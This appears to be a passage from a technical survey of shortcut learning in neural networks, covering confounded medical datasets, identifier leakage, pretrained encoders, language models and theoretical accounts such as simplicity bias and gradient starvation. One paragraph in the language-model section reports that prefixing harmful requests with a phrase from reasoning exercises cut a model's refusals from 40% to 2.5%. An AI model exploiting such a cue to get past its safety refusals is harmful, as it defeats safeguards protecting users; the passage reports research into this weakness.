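Better data can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks to look for specific differences between the positive and negative images in four COVID-19 datasets. COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, had differences in sharpness and contrast that a model could exploit, while the three datasets curated by medical professionals did not. Such a search shows which of the tested cues a dataset contains, but a model trained on it could still use a cue that nobody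 looked for.

More recent work has found that reliance on shortcuts can be hard to detect. *Mask of Truth* (2025) covered different parts of medical images and measured how well convolutional networks could still make the diagnosis. The scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. They gave no sign of one for glaucoma, an eye disease, but the study's other analyses did not rule out a hidden shortcut. A network may use the right part of the eye but rely on the wrong feature within it.

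### Beer, beans and knees

In December 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling published a study in which they trained convolutional networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans, which should be impossible. Medical Independent (2025), a trade publication, reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*, a statement from the researchers' institution, the networks exploited differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Attempts to remove such cues had only marginal success because the networks learned others instead. A network could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

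An AUC of 0.73 is moderate, and an image of a knee may carry some real information about beer drinking. If men drink more beer than women, a network that estimates sex from the size of the knee will predict beer drinking better than chance without using any cues from the equipment. The beer result shows that a network can find something in the image that correlates with the trait, but it doesn't identify what. The experiments in which blocking one cue led a network to use another are better evidence of a shortcut. They also match the encrypted traffic results, where one group of header fields could largely replace another.

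### A patient number that predicted cancer

The shortcut cue in X-ray data is usually in the pixels, but in the 2008 KDD Cup it was in a separate column, the patient number. This annual data-mining contest asked entrants to find breast cancer in data from X-ray images. The training data described 102,294 suspicious spots in 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer, and gave 117 unexplained features for each spot. *Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008), the winning team's report, shows that cancer rates varied sharply with patient number. Cancer was present in 36% of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, but in only 1% of the 414 with numbers between 100,000 and 500,000. Of the 1,044 patients with numbers above 4 million, 18 had cancer. All 18 had numbers below 4.87 million, and only three healthy patients had numbers between 4 million and 4.87 million.

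The team guessed that the number showed which institution or equipment the data came from. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases. Since the test data had the same structure, the pattern held there too.

In the main task, entrants had to rank the spots by how likely they were to be cancer. The score was the area under a curve over a narrow range of false alarms, with a maximum of 0.1. Adding the number range to a linear model raised the score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, so the average share of cancer patients detected rose from about 83% to 88%. The number mattered far more in the other task, where entrants had to list as many definitely healthy patients as possible and were disqualified if they included a single cancer patient. The first cancer patient typically appeared among the first 200 or so in the team's models without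 the number, but at around 1,100 with it, and the team submitted a list of 1,020.

The patient number is an explicit identifier, and the models certainly relied on it, because the team included it on purpose. The models were linear, so this case is not evidence about neural networks in particular. Perlich and colleagues also tried to predict a patient's number range from the other 117 features, using only spots that were not cancer. The AUC was 0.865 for the low-numbered group and 0.75 for the group above 4.87 million. Deleting the number would therefore have left part of the leak in place, and they suspected that every entrant had unknowingly benefited from it.

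### Recognising the patient instead of the disease

Researchers who want to diagnose Parkinson's disease from smartphone data often have dozens of voice recordings per person. If they divide the recordings between training and test sets at random, a model can recognise a speaker by voice and recall the diagnosis from training, much as the traffic classifiers recognised flows. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, call this identity confounding. They cite a review by Saeb and colleagues in which 28 of 62 papers that used repeated measurements for diagnosis had divided the data this way.

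Chaibub Neto and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling the diagnoses between people, so that each person got a random diagnosis that applied to all of their recordings. A person's voice contains no information about a randomly assigned diagnosis, so a model can predict it for a test recording only by recognising the speaker from the training set.

They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times with at least 100 voice recordings from each of 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's. The AUCs for the shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95. The score with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled range, so there was little or no sign that the model had learned anything about the disease. With phone-tapping data from the same number of people, the model again recognised individuals, but it did better with the real diagnoses than with nearly all of the shuffled ones. With more people, recognising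 each of them became harder and the shuffled scores fell.

The input works as a hidden identifier, and the test shows that the models rely on it. But the models were random forests, so this shortcut, too, can occur without a neural network.

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* first trained classifiers to identify the child from a recording of their movements, and they were right every time. This showed that the movements contained the child's identity, but not that the study's autism classifiers used it. A shuffle like the one above, which moved diagnoses between children, confirmed that they did.

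Some researchers still defend splitting the data at random. They argue that people vary so much that a model tested on new people will look worse than it is, because its training set lacks anyone similar. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found some evidence of this in their own data. They recommend recruiting more people, because recognising patients from the training set can raise a model's score but doesn't help it diagnose new patients.

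### How a pretrained encoder passes a shortcut on

A shortcut in a network built for one task affects only that task, but a shortcut in a pretrained encoder can spread to every task developers use it for, as *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns for medical imaging. This can happen even if the encoder was trained without labels.

Suppose an encoder turns each picture into two numbers,

$$\Phi(x) = (a\,t,\; b\,f),$$

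where $t$ is $+1$ if the picture contains lettering and $-1$ if it doesn't, and $f$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for two kinds of truck. Pretraining sets the strengths $a$ and $b$. The similarity between two pictures is

$$\langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle = a^2\,tt' + b^2\,ff'.$$

A linear head on top of the frozen encoder computes $w_1 a t + w_2 b f$. If lettering and truck type predict the label equally well, both weights start at zero, and $a$ is ten times $b$, the lettering's contribution to the output at first grows a hundred times as fast as the truck type's under gradient descent. With enough suitable examples, the head can still learn to rely on truck type, unless $b$ is zero. Every other task that uses the encoder starts with the same $a$ and $b$.

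Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for this in real encoders. CLIP learns from pictures with captions, and its training makes the vector for a picture similar to the vector for its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by giving similar vectors to two altered crops of the same picture. Kauffmann and colleagues trained heads on these encoders to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. They also compared them with a network of the same design trained with labels in the ordinary way. Then they changed the test pictures so that a suspected cue no longer helped. They put a logo on every truck picture, and kept only the fish pictures that showed people, balancing the number from each class. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

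| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered only CLIP's accuracy. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy on pictures with the logo rose to 85.0%. So CLIP's encoder passed on lettering, a spurious feature, and the head relied on it. The fish result is less clear because pictures with people in them may be harder to classify, and even the network trained with labels lost two points.

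Kauffmann and colleagues trace these differences mainly to the encoders' pretraining tasks. Lettering helps match a picture with its caption, so CLIP's training amplifies it. A person in the middle of a picture tends to remain after cropping, which may be why SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to people and hardly at all to fish. All three encoders used the same weights for both tasks, but only CLIP had trouble with logos, so sharing an encoder between tasks does not by itself make it sensitive to a given irrelevant cue.

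Kauffmann and colleagues' medical example used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology pictures and captions. They gave it data much like DeGrave and colleagues' first set, except that some of the pictures from the COVID-19 repository were negative. The head scored 88.6% overall and classified every NIH picture correctly, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative pictures from the repository. A method for explaining similarity suggested that the encoder was matching pictures by the text printed on them. The 40% comes from only 25 pictures, and they did not remove the text to see whether the errors stopped, so the evidence that the model relied on the text is weaker than in the truck example.

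Kauffmann and colleagues also found a case where the irrelevant input was close to pure noise. Factories use anomaly detectors to find defective products. One simple detector scores a picture by its pixel-by-pixel distance from pictures of good products, and part of that distance came from fine grain in irrelevant parts of the picture. When they switched to a smoother method of shrinking the pictures, the grain disappeared, the anomaly scores dropped, and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. That detector has no trained encoder, but PatchCore, which uses a pretrained network, also lost accuracy, with its F1 score falling from 0.92 to 0.85.

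### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models learn from text in which a sentence's grammatical form often correlates with its topic. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would use this form to choose its answer in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples of simple facts, such as which country a city is in or what genre a work belongs to. Each kind of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. The wording was deliberately vague, so a sentence might state only that Paris is somehow associated with France.

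The instruction-tuned models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly when the pattern was familiar. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 51% when Shaib and colleagues put the same facts into a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. It stayed at 90% to 93% when they replaced key words with their opposites but kept the pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was as vulnerable as the smallest, with one billion.

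This experiment shows reliance on the sentence pattern, a spurious feature. But the wording was so vague that the pattern was often the best clue to which fact the sentence was about. The experiment shows that a language model will learn such a cue if the training data contain it, but not how often ordinary training data do. The paper's best-known example, in which a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", overstates the effect. Across all the facts, random words in the right pattern got the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time.

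Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not fine-tuned themselves. In one task, the models judged the sentiment of short messages in which some words had been replaced by synonyms. A pattern counted as in-domain for a message if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as cross-domain if it had not. GPT-4o scored 69% with in-domain patterns and 36% with cross-domain ones. Shaib and colleagues call this result speculative because they do not know whether GPT-4o was trained on the dataset. Another weakness is that a model that was merely inconsistent, with no link between patterns and subjects, would also do worse on the cross-domain patterns.

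The same cue can affect safety. OLMo-2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when Shaib and colleagues began each request with a phrase from a set of reasoning exercises. A phrase from a set of maths problems instead raised refusals to 48%. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

### Irrelevant facts in the tests of 2026

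If a maths problem about the price of apples mentions the shopkeeper's age, that age is an uninformative feature. Researchers can measure a model's reliance on such features directly by adding one to a problem and checking whether the answer changes. GSM-IC, one of the early tests, did this with school maths problems, and *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports that accuracy fell substantially. The models in that test are long out of date, but newer models still have the weakness.

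Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, report that a single irrelevant clause can still make accuracy on word problems collapse. In the model, successive layers identify the type of problem, choose the operations, attach numbers to them and calculate. The irrelevant clause interferes with the choice of operations through a particular set of attention heads, the components that control which words influence one another. Their experiments confirmed that these heads help cause the failure. One possible reason is that ordinary school problems rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need. A model that uses every number would then do well in training but fail when a number is irrelevant, which would make this a shortcut in the strict sense.

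Irrelevant facts can lower the accuracy of reasoning models too. *Wrong and More Confident* (July 2026) tested 38 language models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. Models that reason by default were much more accurate than models with no reasoning mode (66.5% compared with 44.3%), but the red herring lowered accuracy by a similar amount for every type of model, between 11.4 and 13.9 percentage points. Because the reasoning models scored higher, they lost a smaller share of their accuracy. The study compared different models rather than the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Models released since then may do better.

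A small amount of misleading material can cause much of the loss in accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) gave models questions along with a long set of passages, and varied how many of the irrelevant passages were misleading, meaning they seemed to bear on the question but didn't contain the answer. In most combinations of model and dataset, the first 10% of the misleading passages accounted for more of the total loss in accuracy than the 10% expected if each did equal harm.

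Models that reason about pictures have a similar problem. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared reasoning models with the base models they were built from. The reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant objects more often, and the difference was especially consistent in wrong answers. The paper concludes that reasoning can amplify a distraction once the model has treated it as evidence. But longer answers leave more room to mention things, so counting mentions cannot show that the distraction caused the error. *Back to the Question* (2026) can show whether distractions cause errors, because it adds only irrelevant pictures and keeps the question, the relevant picture and the right answer the same.

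## Why does training favour the shortcut over the intended signal?

Sometimes the shortcut is worth using because the core feature is imperfect, as with the cows and camels, whose shape was only 90% reliable. It is harder to explain why networks often rely on a shortcut even when the core feature completely determines the label and they could get a perfect score without the shortcut.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar analyse how a small network learns in this case, starting from random weights. They find that the network learns the shortcut first because the shortcut correlates with the label on its own. The shortcut then classifies most examples correctly, so training does little to push the network to learn anything else.

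### A shortcut with a head start

Each input in their model is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on the first two:

$$y = -x_1 x_2.$$

The label is $+1$ if the first two numbers in the input, $x_1$ and $x_2$, differ and $-1$ if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or, or XOR. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$ and the opposite of the label with probability $\lambda$. The other $d-3$ numbers are random. Examples where $x_3$ equals the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group.

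If $\lambda$ is 0.1, copying $x_3$ gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the correlation between $x_3$ and the label is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The product of the first two numbers determines the label exactly, but neither number is correlated with the label on its own. Since $x_1^2 = 1$, the product $y x_1$ equals $-x_2$, which averages zero, and the same reasoning applies to $x_2$.

The network has $p$ units, or neurons, and computes

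$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x).$$

Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and is active only if the sum is positive. The sign of $f$ is the prediction. At first all the weights are tiny, so $f$ is close to zero and every example has about the same influence. Gradient descent then changes a neuron's weight on input $x_i$ in proportion to $a$ times the average of $y x_i$ over all examples, where examples that leave the neuron inactive count as zero.

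For the shortcut, this average is about $0.8 \times \tfrac12 = 0.4$, because a typical neuron is active on half the examples. For $x_1$, it is the average of $-x_2$, with inactive examples counted as zero. That differs from zero only if $x_2$ affects whether the neuron is active, and at the start of training it hardly does. With 100 inputs, a typical weight is a tenth of the length of the weight vector. The neuron is then active on about 54% of examples with one value of $x_2$ and 46% with the other, so the average is about 0.04. With 10,000 inputs it is about 0.004, while the shortcut's average is still 0.4.

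LaBonte and Muthukumar describe the shortcut as having a head start over the signal. Both features can grow exponentially, but the initial push towards the signal is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$.

### Three phases of training

The first phase, Ia, is very short. Each neuron's weight on $x_3$ needs to have the same sign as its output weight $a$. Random starting weights often have the wrong sign, and gradient descent corrects this during the phase.

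In phase Ib, a larger $a$ makes the weight on $x_3$ grow faster, and a larger weight on $x_3$ makes $a$ grow faster, so both grow exponentially. After a number of steps proportional to $\log\log d$ divided by the step size $\eta$, the network's prediction is the value of $x_3$ on nearly every example, while the signal weights have barely changed.

Phase II takes up most of the training. Here the logistic loss, the usual loss for classification, matters. Call $\gamma = y f(x)$ the margin of an example, which is positive if the prediction is right and large if it is also confident. Up to a constant, the loss multiplies an example's gradient by

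$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}}.$$

This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.018 at a margin of 4. A majority example that the shortcut classifies with margin 4 therefore has about one twenty-eighth of its original influence on the weights, even though it could have helped the network learn XOR. Minority examples have margins of about $-4$ and a factor of 0.982, so they keep pushing the weights towards XOR, but there are very few of them if $\lambda$ is small.

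A large shortcut weight also keeps each neuron from learning the intended signal. Once $x_3$ alone determines whether a neuron is active, regardless of $x_2$, the average that drives learning about $x_1$ shrinks towards zero.

The main theorem covers a training run of about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps. By the end of it, with high probability,

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{majority}} \ge 1 - d^{-C} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Acc}_{\text{minority}} \le d^{-C}$$

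for a large constant $C$. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group. Margalit Glasgow had proved in 2024 that the same kind of network learns XOR in about this many steps if there is no shortcut, so the training is long enough for the signal to be learnable.

The most important assumption is that $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the share of minority examples has to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The proof also requires small starting weights, small steps, very large batches, fresh examples at every step and more than $\log^5 d$ neurons, which would be about 2,000 for 100 inputs. A simulation with 100 inputs, 10 neurons and $\lambda = 0.1$ went through the same phases, so that many neurons may be needed only for the proof.

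### When counterexamples are common

The shortcut's growth limits itself if $\lambda$ stays fixed. Majority examples push its weight up and minority examples push it down, and the two cancel when

$$(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}, \quad\text{so}\quad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the shortcut stops growing at a margin of 2.2, well before it reaches 4. At that point each group contributes $\lambda(1-\lambda) = 0.09$. These contributions cancel for the shortcut, but they add up for the signal because XOR is correct in both groups.

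LaBonte and Muthukumar use this to estimate when the signal overtakes the shortcut in a simplified one-neuron model. The values in the table come from their formula, with a step size of 0.05 and a starting signal weight of 0.001, and exclude the time the shortcut takes to reach its plateau.

| Share of counterexamples ($\lambda$) | Margin at which the shortcut stops growing | Combined push towards the signal | Steps until the signal overtakes |
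|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.18 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.020 | 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.002 | 11,400 |

Simulations of the full network gave similar results. When $\lambda$ was large enough, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several neurons learned XOR at around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly, but it retained the shortcut. Some neurons specialised in the signal and others in the shortcut, with almost no overlap. GuanWen Qiu, Da Kuang and Surbhi Goel had reported such separate subnetworks in 2024. There is no full proof yet for a fixed $\lambda$, so the theorem shows that the network learns the shortcut first, and that the shortcut dominates within this training budget if counterexamples are extremely rare, but it does not rule out recovery.

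### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave a precise form to the older idea that networks prefer simple features. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. A feature is simplest if one threshold separates the classes. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate along a line, so five slabs need four thresholds.

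One of their datasets had 50 inputs, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. For one input, a single threshold separated the two classes. For the other 49, the classes alternated across five slabs of values. After training, randomising the simple input reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomising all 49 others had no effect. In a version with images, each picture had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

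Networks still relied on the simple input when doing so lowered their accuracy. Shah and colleagues added noise to that input so that it could predict only 95% of labels, and gave the other inputs seven slabs each. Networks trained without the simple input learned the slabs and scored 100%, while those trained with it scored about 95% on new data and 50% when the simple input was randomised.

Their theorem concerns a network with one threshold input, one three-slab input and many noise inputs. In the three-slab input, one class sits in the middle and the other on both sides. If the two sides are equally common, this input has zero correlation with the label, like $x_1$ in the XOR model, so the threshold input gets the same sort of head start. Under the theorem, the threshold input's weight ends up larger than the three-slab input's by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$.

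Later work confirmed the bias but narrowed the claim that it is extreme. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial datasets, where features are easy to define. It gives a general definition of the bias and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) examines which classes networks confuse and finds that networks still use the real object when a spurious feature is present. It compares extreme simplicity bias to a decision tree with one level, and what networks learn to a tree with several.

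The seven-slab result seems to conflict with the XOR simulations, where the network eventually learned the signal from a steady supply of counterexamples. One likely reason for the difference is that seven slabs are harder to learn than XOR. Another is that Shah and colleagues trained on a fixed set of examples. Their networks scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data but only about 95% on new data, so they had fitted most of the exceptions individually without learning the slabs. The XOR networks could not do this because they saw fresh examples at every step.

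### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way common features can hinder the learning of rare ones. If one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, learning the common feature soon makes the loss small and leaves little gradient for learning the rare one.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of different strength. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$, and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

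$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

meaning that a stronger feature $i$ leads to a weaker response to feature $j$. They proved that this happens under the logistic loss when two features of unequal strength interact. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, a common approximation for very wide networks. Its "features" are also mathematical directions, which need not match anything a person would recognise, such as colour or shape.

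Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate training favouring a shortcut with two crescents of points that curve around each other. If no straight line separates the crescents, a network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just fit between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and put the boundary very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

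They also describe a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can get every position in the book right by following the arrows, so training doesn't push it to learn chess, even though the book contains the information it would need.

The Colored MNIST experiment is weaker evidence of a bias towards shortcuts than it appears. A network classifies handwritten digits as low or high, and the digit's colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training data on average. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on test data where the colour usually disagreed with the label. But the labels contain deliberate errors, so the digit itself predicts at most 75% of them. The best rule for the training data therefore follows the colour whenever the two conflict, and a network that learned this rule would also fail the test.

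The experiment with photographs of celebrities is more convincing. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and only 0.85% of the training pictures showed blond men. An ordinary network was 94.6% accurate on average but only 40.4% accurate on blond men, its worst group. Penalising the network for outputs that differed from chosen values raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%, so the training pictures contained enough information for a network to do much better.

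The XOR theorem supports the mechanism without relying on the linear approximation, but it covers only one signal and one shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starving the weaker features may also protect the network from overfitting if the dominant feature stays reliable.

### When the core feature is just as simple

In the XOR and slab datasets, the core feature was harder to learn than the shortcut. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examined why classifiers use a shortcut even when the core feature is easy to learn. It studied tasks where the core feature determines the label, a linear rule is enough, and the shortcut takes only two values and does not perfectly predict the label. The core feature has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of the shortcut given the label.

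They found two causes. They call the first a statistical skew, and a calculation with two inputs shows how it works. Let the core input $c$ equal the label, and let the shortcut $s$ equal the label 90% of the time. A linear classifier computes $w_c c + w_s s$. At the start, gradient descent pushes $w_c$ with strength 1 and $w_s$ with strength 0.8. Later the few counterexamples balance the majority, when

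$$0.9\,e^{-(w_c + w_s)} = 0.1\,e^{-(w_c - w_s)}, \quad\text{so}\quad w_s = \tfrac12\log 9 \approx 1.1.$$

The core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. With a step size of 0.1, the shortcut's weight takes about a million steps to fall to a tenth of the core weight. Until then, the classifier can make mistakes if the core feature is faint or the shortcut is stronger than it was in training.

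The second cause, a geometric skew, can remain even if training continues indefinitely. Real examples vary, so fitting more of them by shape takes larger weights. Long training tends towards the smallest weights that classify every example with a given margin. A classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the background for the majority of examples and making the shape weights just large enough to fit the few exceptions.

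Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on random features of handwritten digits, with an added two-valued input to represent the background. As they strengthened the link between this input and the label, accuracy fell steadily on data where the link was reversed. They also showed that, in tasks this easy, linear classifiers don't rely on the shortcut if neither skew is present. A difference in complexity can therefore cause shortcut learning, but shortcut learning can also occur without one.

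### Predictive features and available ones

Simplicity is only one reason a feature may be easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish between how often a feature gives the right label (its predictivity) and how easily a network can extract it (its availability).

In one study, researchers generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature that predicted the correct class 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so less often. They multiplied each number by a strength they chose, spread it over 100 inputs, and measured how much more a trained network used the shortcut than the best possible classifier would. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong as the core feature, networks relied on it too heavily, and deeper networks did so more.

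Strength has a large effect on speed because a stronger input produces both a larger gradient and a larger change in the output for the same change in weight. In a linear model, the shortcut's influence would at first grow more than 3,000 times as fast as the core feature's. Even so, linear models showed relatively little bias towards the shortcut at the end of training, whereas adding a single nonlinear hidden layer produced a bias. Rescaling an input does not change which linear rule fits best, so further training can correct a linear model's early reliance on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues also proved, with several approximations, that wide two-layer networks have this bias if they are nonlinear but not if they are linear.

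In images, a feature's availability can depend on the size of the object that carries it. In one experiment, each image contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, and their colours were the two features. An image network relied more on the colour of the larger object. When the shortcut's object was four times the size of the other, the network relied more on the shortcut, even though it was less predictive than the other colour. This may be one reason networks that classify animals use the background, which usually fills more of a photograph than the animal does.

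*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves a related result about early training. If the ratio of noise to feature strength is much smaller for the spurious feature than for the core feature, the network's output at this stage depends almost entirely on the spurious feature, even though the core feature is more predictive. The proof relies on a linear approximation and the squared-error loss.

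### Does the randomness of training help?

Gradient descent can use the whole training set at each step or a small random batch. Li and colleagues argue that this choice can determine whether the network comes to rely on the core feature or the shortcut. They model training as a game in which each example is a player with two strategies. One mainly strengthens a part of the network that detects the core feature, and the other a part that detects the shortcut. An example's payoff is the drop in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

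If most examples follow the shortcut strategy, a lone example that follows the core strategy has almost no influence on an update averaged over the whole dataset, but in a batch of 128 it supplies 1/128 of the update. Under the paper's assumptions, every example ends up on the shortcut strategy with full-batch training and on the core strategy with small-batch training. The paper also shows that noise in the data favours the shortcut beyond a certain level, while randomness in the optimisation works against it.

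These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. The two subnetworks must already exist and barely interact, and the strategies must pull in perpendicular directions with equal force. One trained network gives some support for the first assumption. Of the 32 neurons in its last hidden layer, three were enough to recover the digit and a different one was enough to recover the colour. The XOR simulations also produced separate subnetworks, but these formed only during training and only with enough counterexamples.

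There is little direct evidence on whether batch size affects reliance on the shortcut. On Colored MNIST, Li and colleagues found that full-batch training scored 97.10% and small-batch training scored 98.06%, but colour still matched the label in the data they used, so the scores are a poor measure of reliance on colour. Plots of the network's gradients are more relevant, because examples clustered by colour after full-batch training and by digit after small-batch training. The XOR theorem cannot resolve the question because it requires very large batches, which remove most of the randomness.

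### Do these accounts cover identifiers?

Some shortcuts are simple and highly available, so a network should learn them early. For example, the source hospital of an X-ray takes only a few values, correlates directly with the diagnosis in the pooled data, and leaves traces in most parts of the image. A server address that appears in thousands of packets from one website is also simple and highly available.

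ET-BERT came to rely heavily on TCP sequence numbers and similar fields, although simplicity bias suggests that a network would ignore sequence numbers. If we sort 1,000 flows from two equally common websites by their random starting sequence numbers, the website changes about 500 times along the list. By the measure that Shah and colleagues use, the sequence number is therefore a feature with about 500 slabs, and they note that gradient-based training fails on features of this type when the number of slabs is large. Its correlation with the website is also close to zero, so correlation doesn't help the network learn it early.

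The way the network receives the number may be part of the explanation. ET-BERT learns a separate vector for each of the 65,536 possible values of its two-byte units. Most of the 1,000 flows would have a first unit that no other flow shares, so the network could learn a lookup table from unit to website. Such a table is a linear rule, even if the numbers look irregular when placed in order. But only packets from one flow contribute to each entry, so the network would probably learn common patterns first and the table later, from packets it still gets wrong. Many such packets would remain, since ET-BERT did far worse when it trained without these fields. This is a conjecture, because none of the experiments above tracked the order in which a traffic model learns its inputs.

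The theorems do not cover an identifier with a separate value for every flow or patient. The shortcut in the XOR model is a single two-valued input, Nagarajan and colleagues also restrict theirs to two values, and Li and colleagues require a feature to have exactly as many values as there are classes. A network uses such an identifier in a way that is closer to memorising individual examples, which it can also do with pure noise.

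## Why do networks use inputs that carry no signal at all?

An uninformative input cannot improve predictions on new data, but a network can still use it to reduce training loss. This is easiest when the training set is small, because some input may then match the labels by chance, or when an input has so many distinct values that the network can store a label for each value.

### Matches by chance

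Suppose a table has 10 rows, a label with two possible values, and 2,000 columns of fair coin tosses. Each column has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the label in every row, so on average about two columns match it perfectly. About two more are wrong in every row, and a model that can flip the answer can use those equally well. If the table also has a core feature that determines the label, a model can't use those ten rows to distinguish it from the coin-toss columns that fit by chance.

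With $k$ random columns and $n$ rows, the expected number of perfect matches is $k/2^n$. Ten more rows reduce it from 2 to 0.002, and one extra row offsets a doubling of the columns. A method that tests columns one at a time therefore needs a number of rows that grows only with the logarithm of the number of columns.

A network adds up weighted columns, so it can fit the labels even if no single column matches them. If there are at least as many columns as rows, and no row is a weighted sum of the others, then for any labels, even random ones, some set of weights reproduces them exactly.

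Useless columns do some harm even when rows outnumber them, because each one lets the model fit a little of the noise in the labels. In ordinary least-squares regression on normally distributed inputs, 100 useless columns raise the squared error on new data by about 11% with 1,000 rows, but by only 0.1% with 100,000. Enough labelled data therefore solves the problem if the number of useless columns is fixed.

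### How an embedding table stores the labels

More data may not help with an identifier, because new records often bring new values. Click prediction is the best-studied example. Online platforms train networks to predict whether a user will click on an item, and many of the inputs are identifiers such as item numbers. The encoder is an embedding table, which holds a row of trainable numbers for each value, and a decoder combines the rows into a prediction. Training changes a row only when its value appears in the current batch.

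In *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) trained click-through rate models on data from Alibaba's advertising system. The training set had 10.1 million examples and 22.1 million different values across seven fields, and each item number appeared only 11 times on average. Accuracy on the next day's data rose during the first pass over the training set, then dropped sharply at the start of the second.

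The drop remained even when each row of the embedding table held a single number. It disappeared when Zhang and colleagues removed the item numbers and the lists of items each user had clicked before, but the model then did worse than one trained for a single pass with all the inputs. They also froze parts of the network after the first pass. Training only the decoder still caused the drop, while training only the embedding table reduced it. The decoder was adapting to rows that earlier training had already fitted to the same labels.

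Lettich and Gupta (2026), in *Beyond One Epoch*, explain the timing with a model that has an exact solution. Each record with a given identifier value has the label $y = \mu + \varepsilon$. Here $\mu$ is what the identifier really says about the label, with variance $\tau^2$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, with variance $\nu^2$. After $N$ records, the table stores their average label, which differs from $\mu$ by an error with variance $\Sigma = \nu^2/N$. The decoder multiplies the stored number by a weight $w$. The best weights for new records and for records already used in training are

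$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \Sigma} \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{repeat}} = 1.$$

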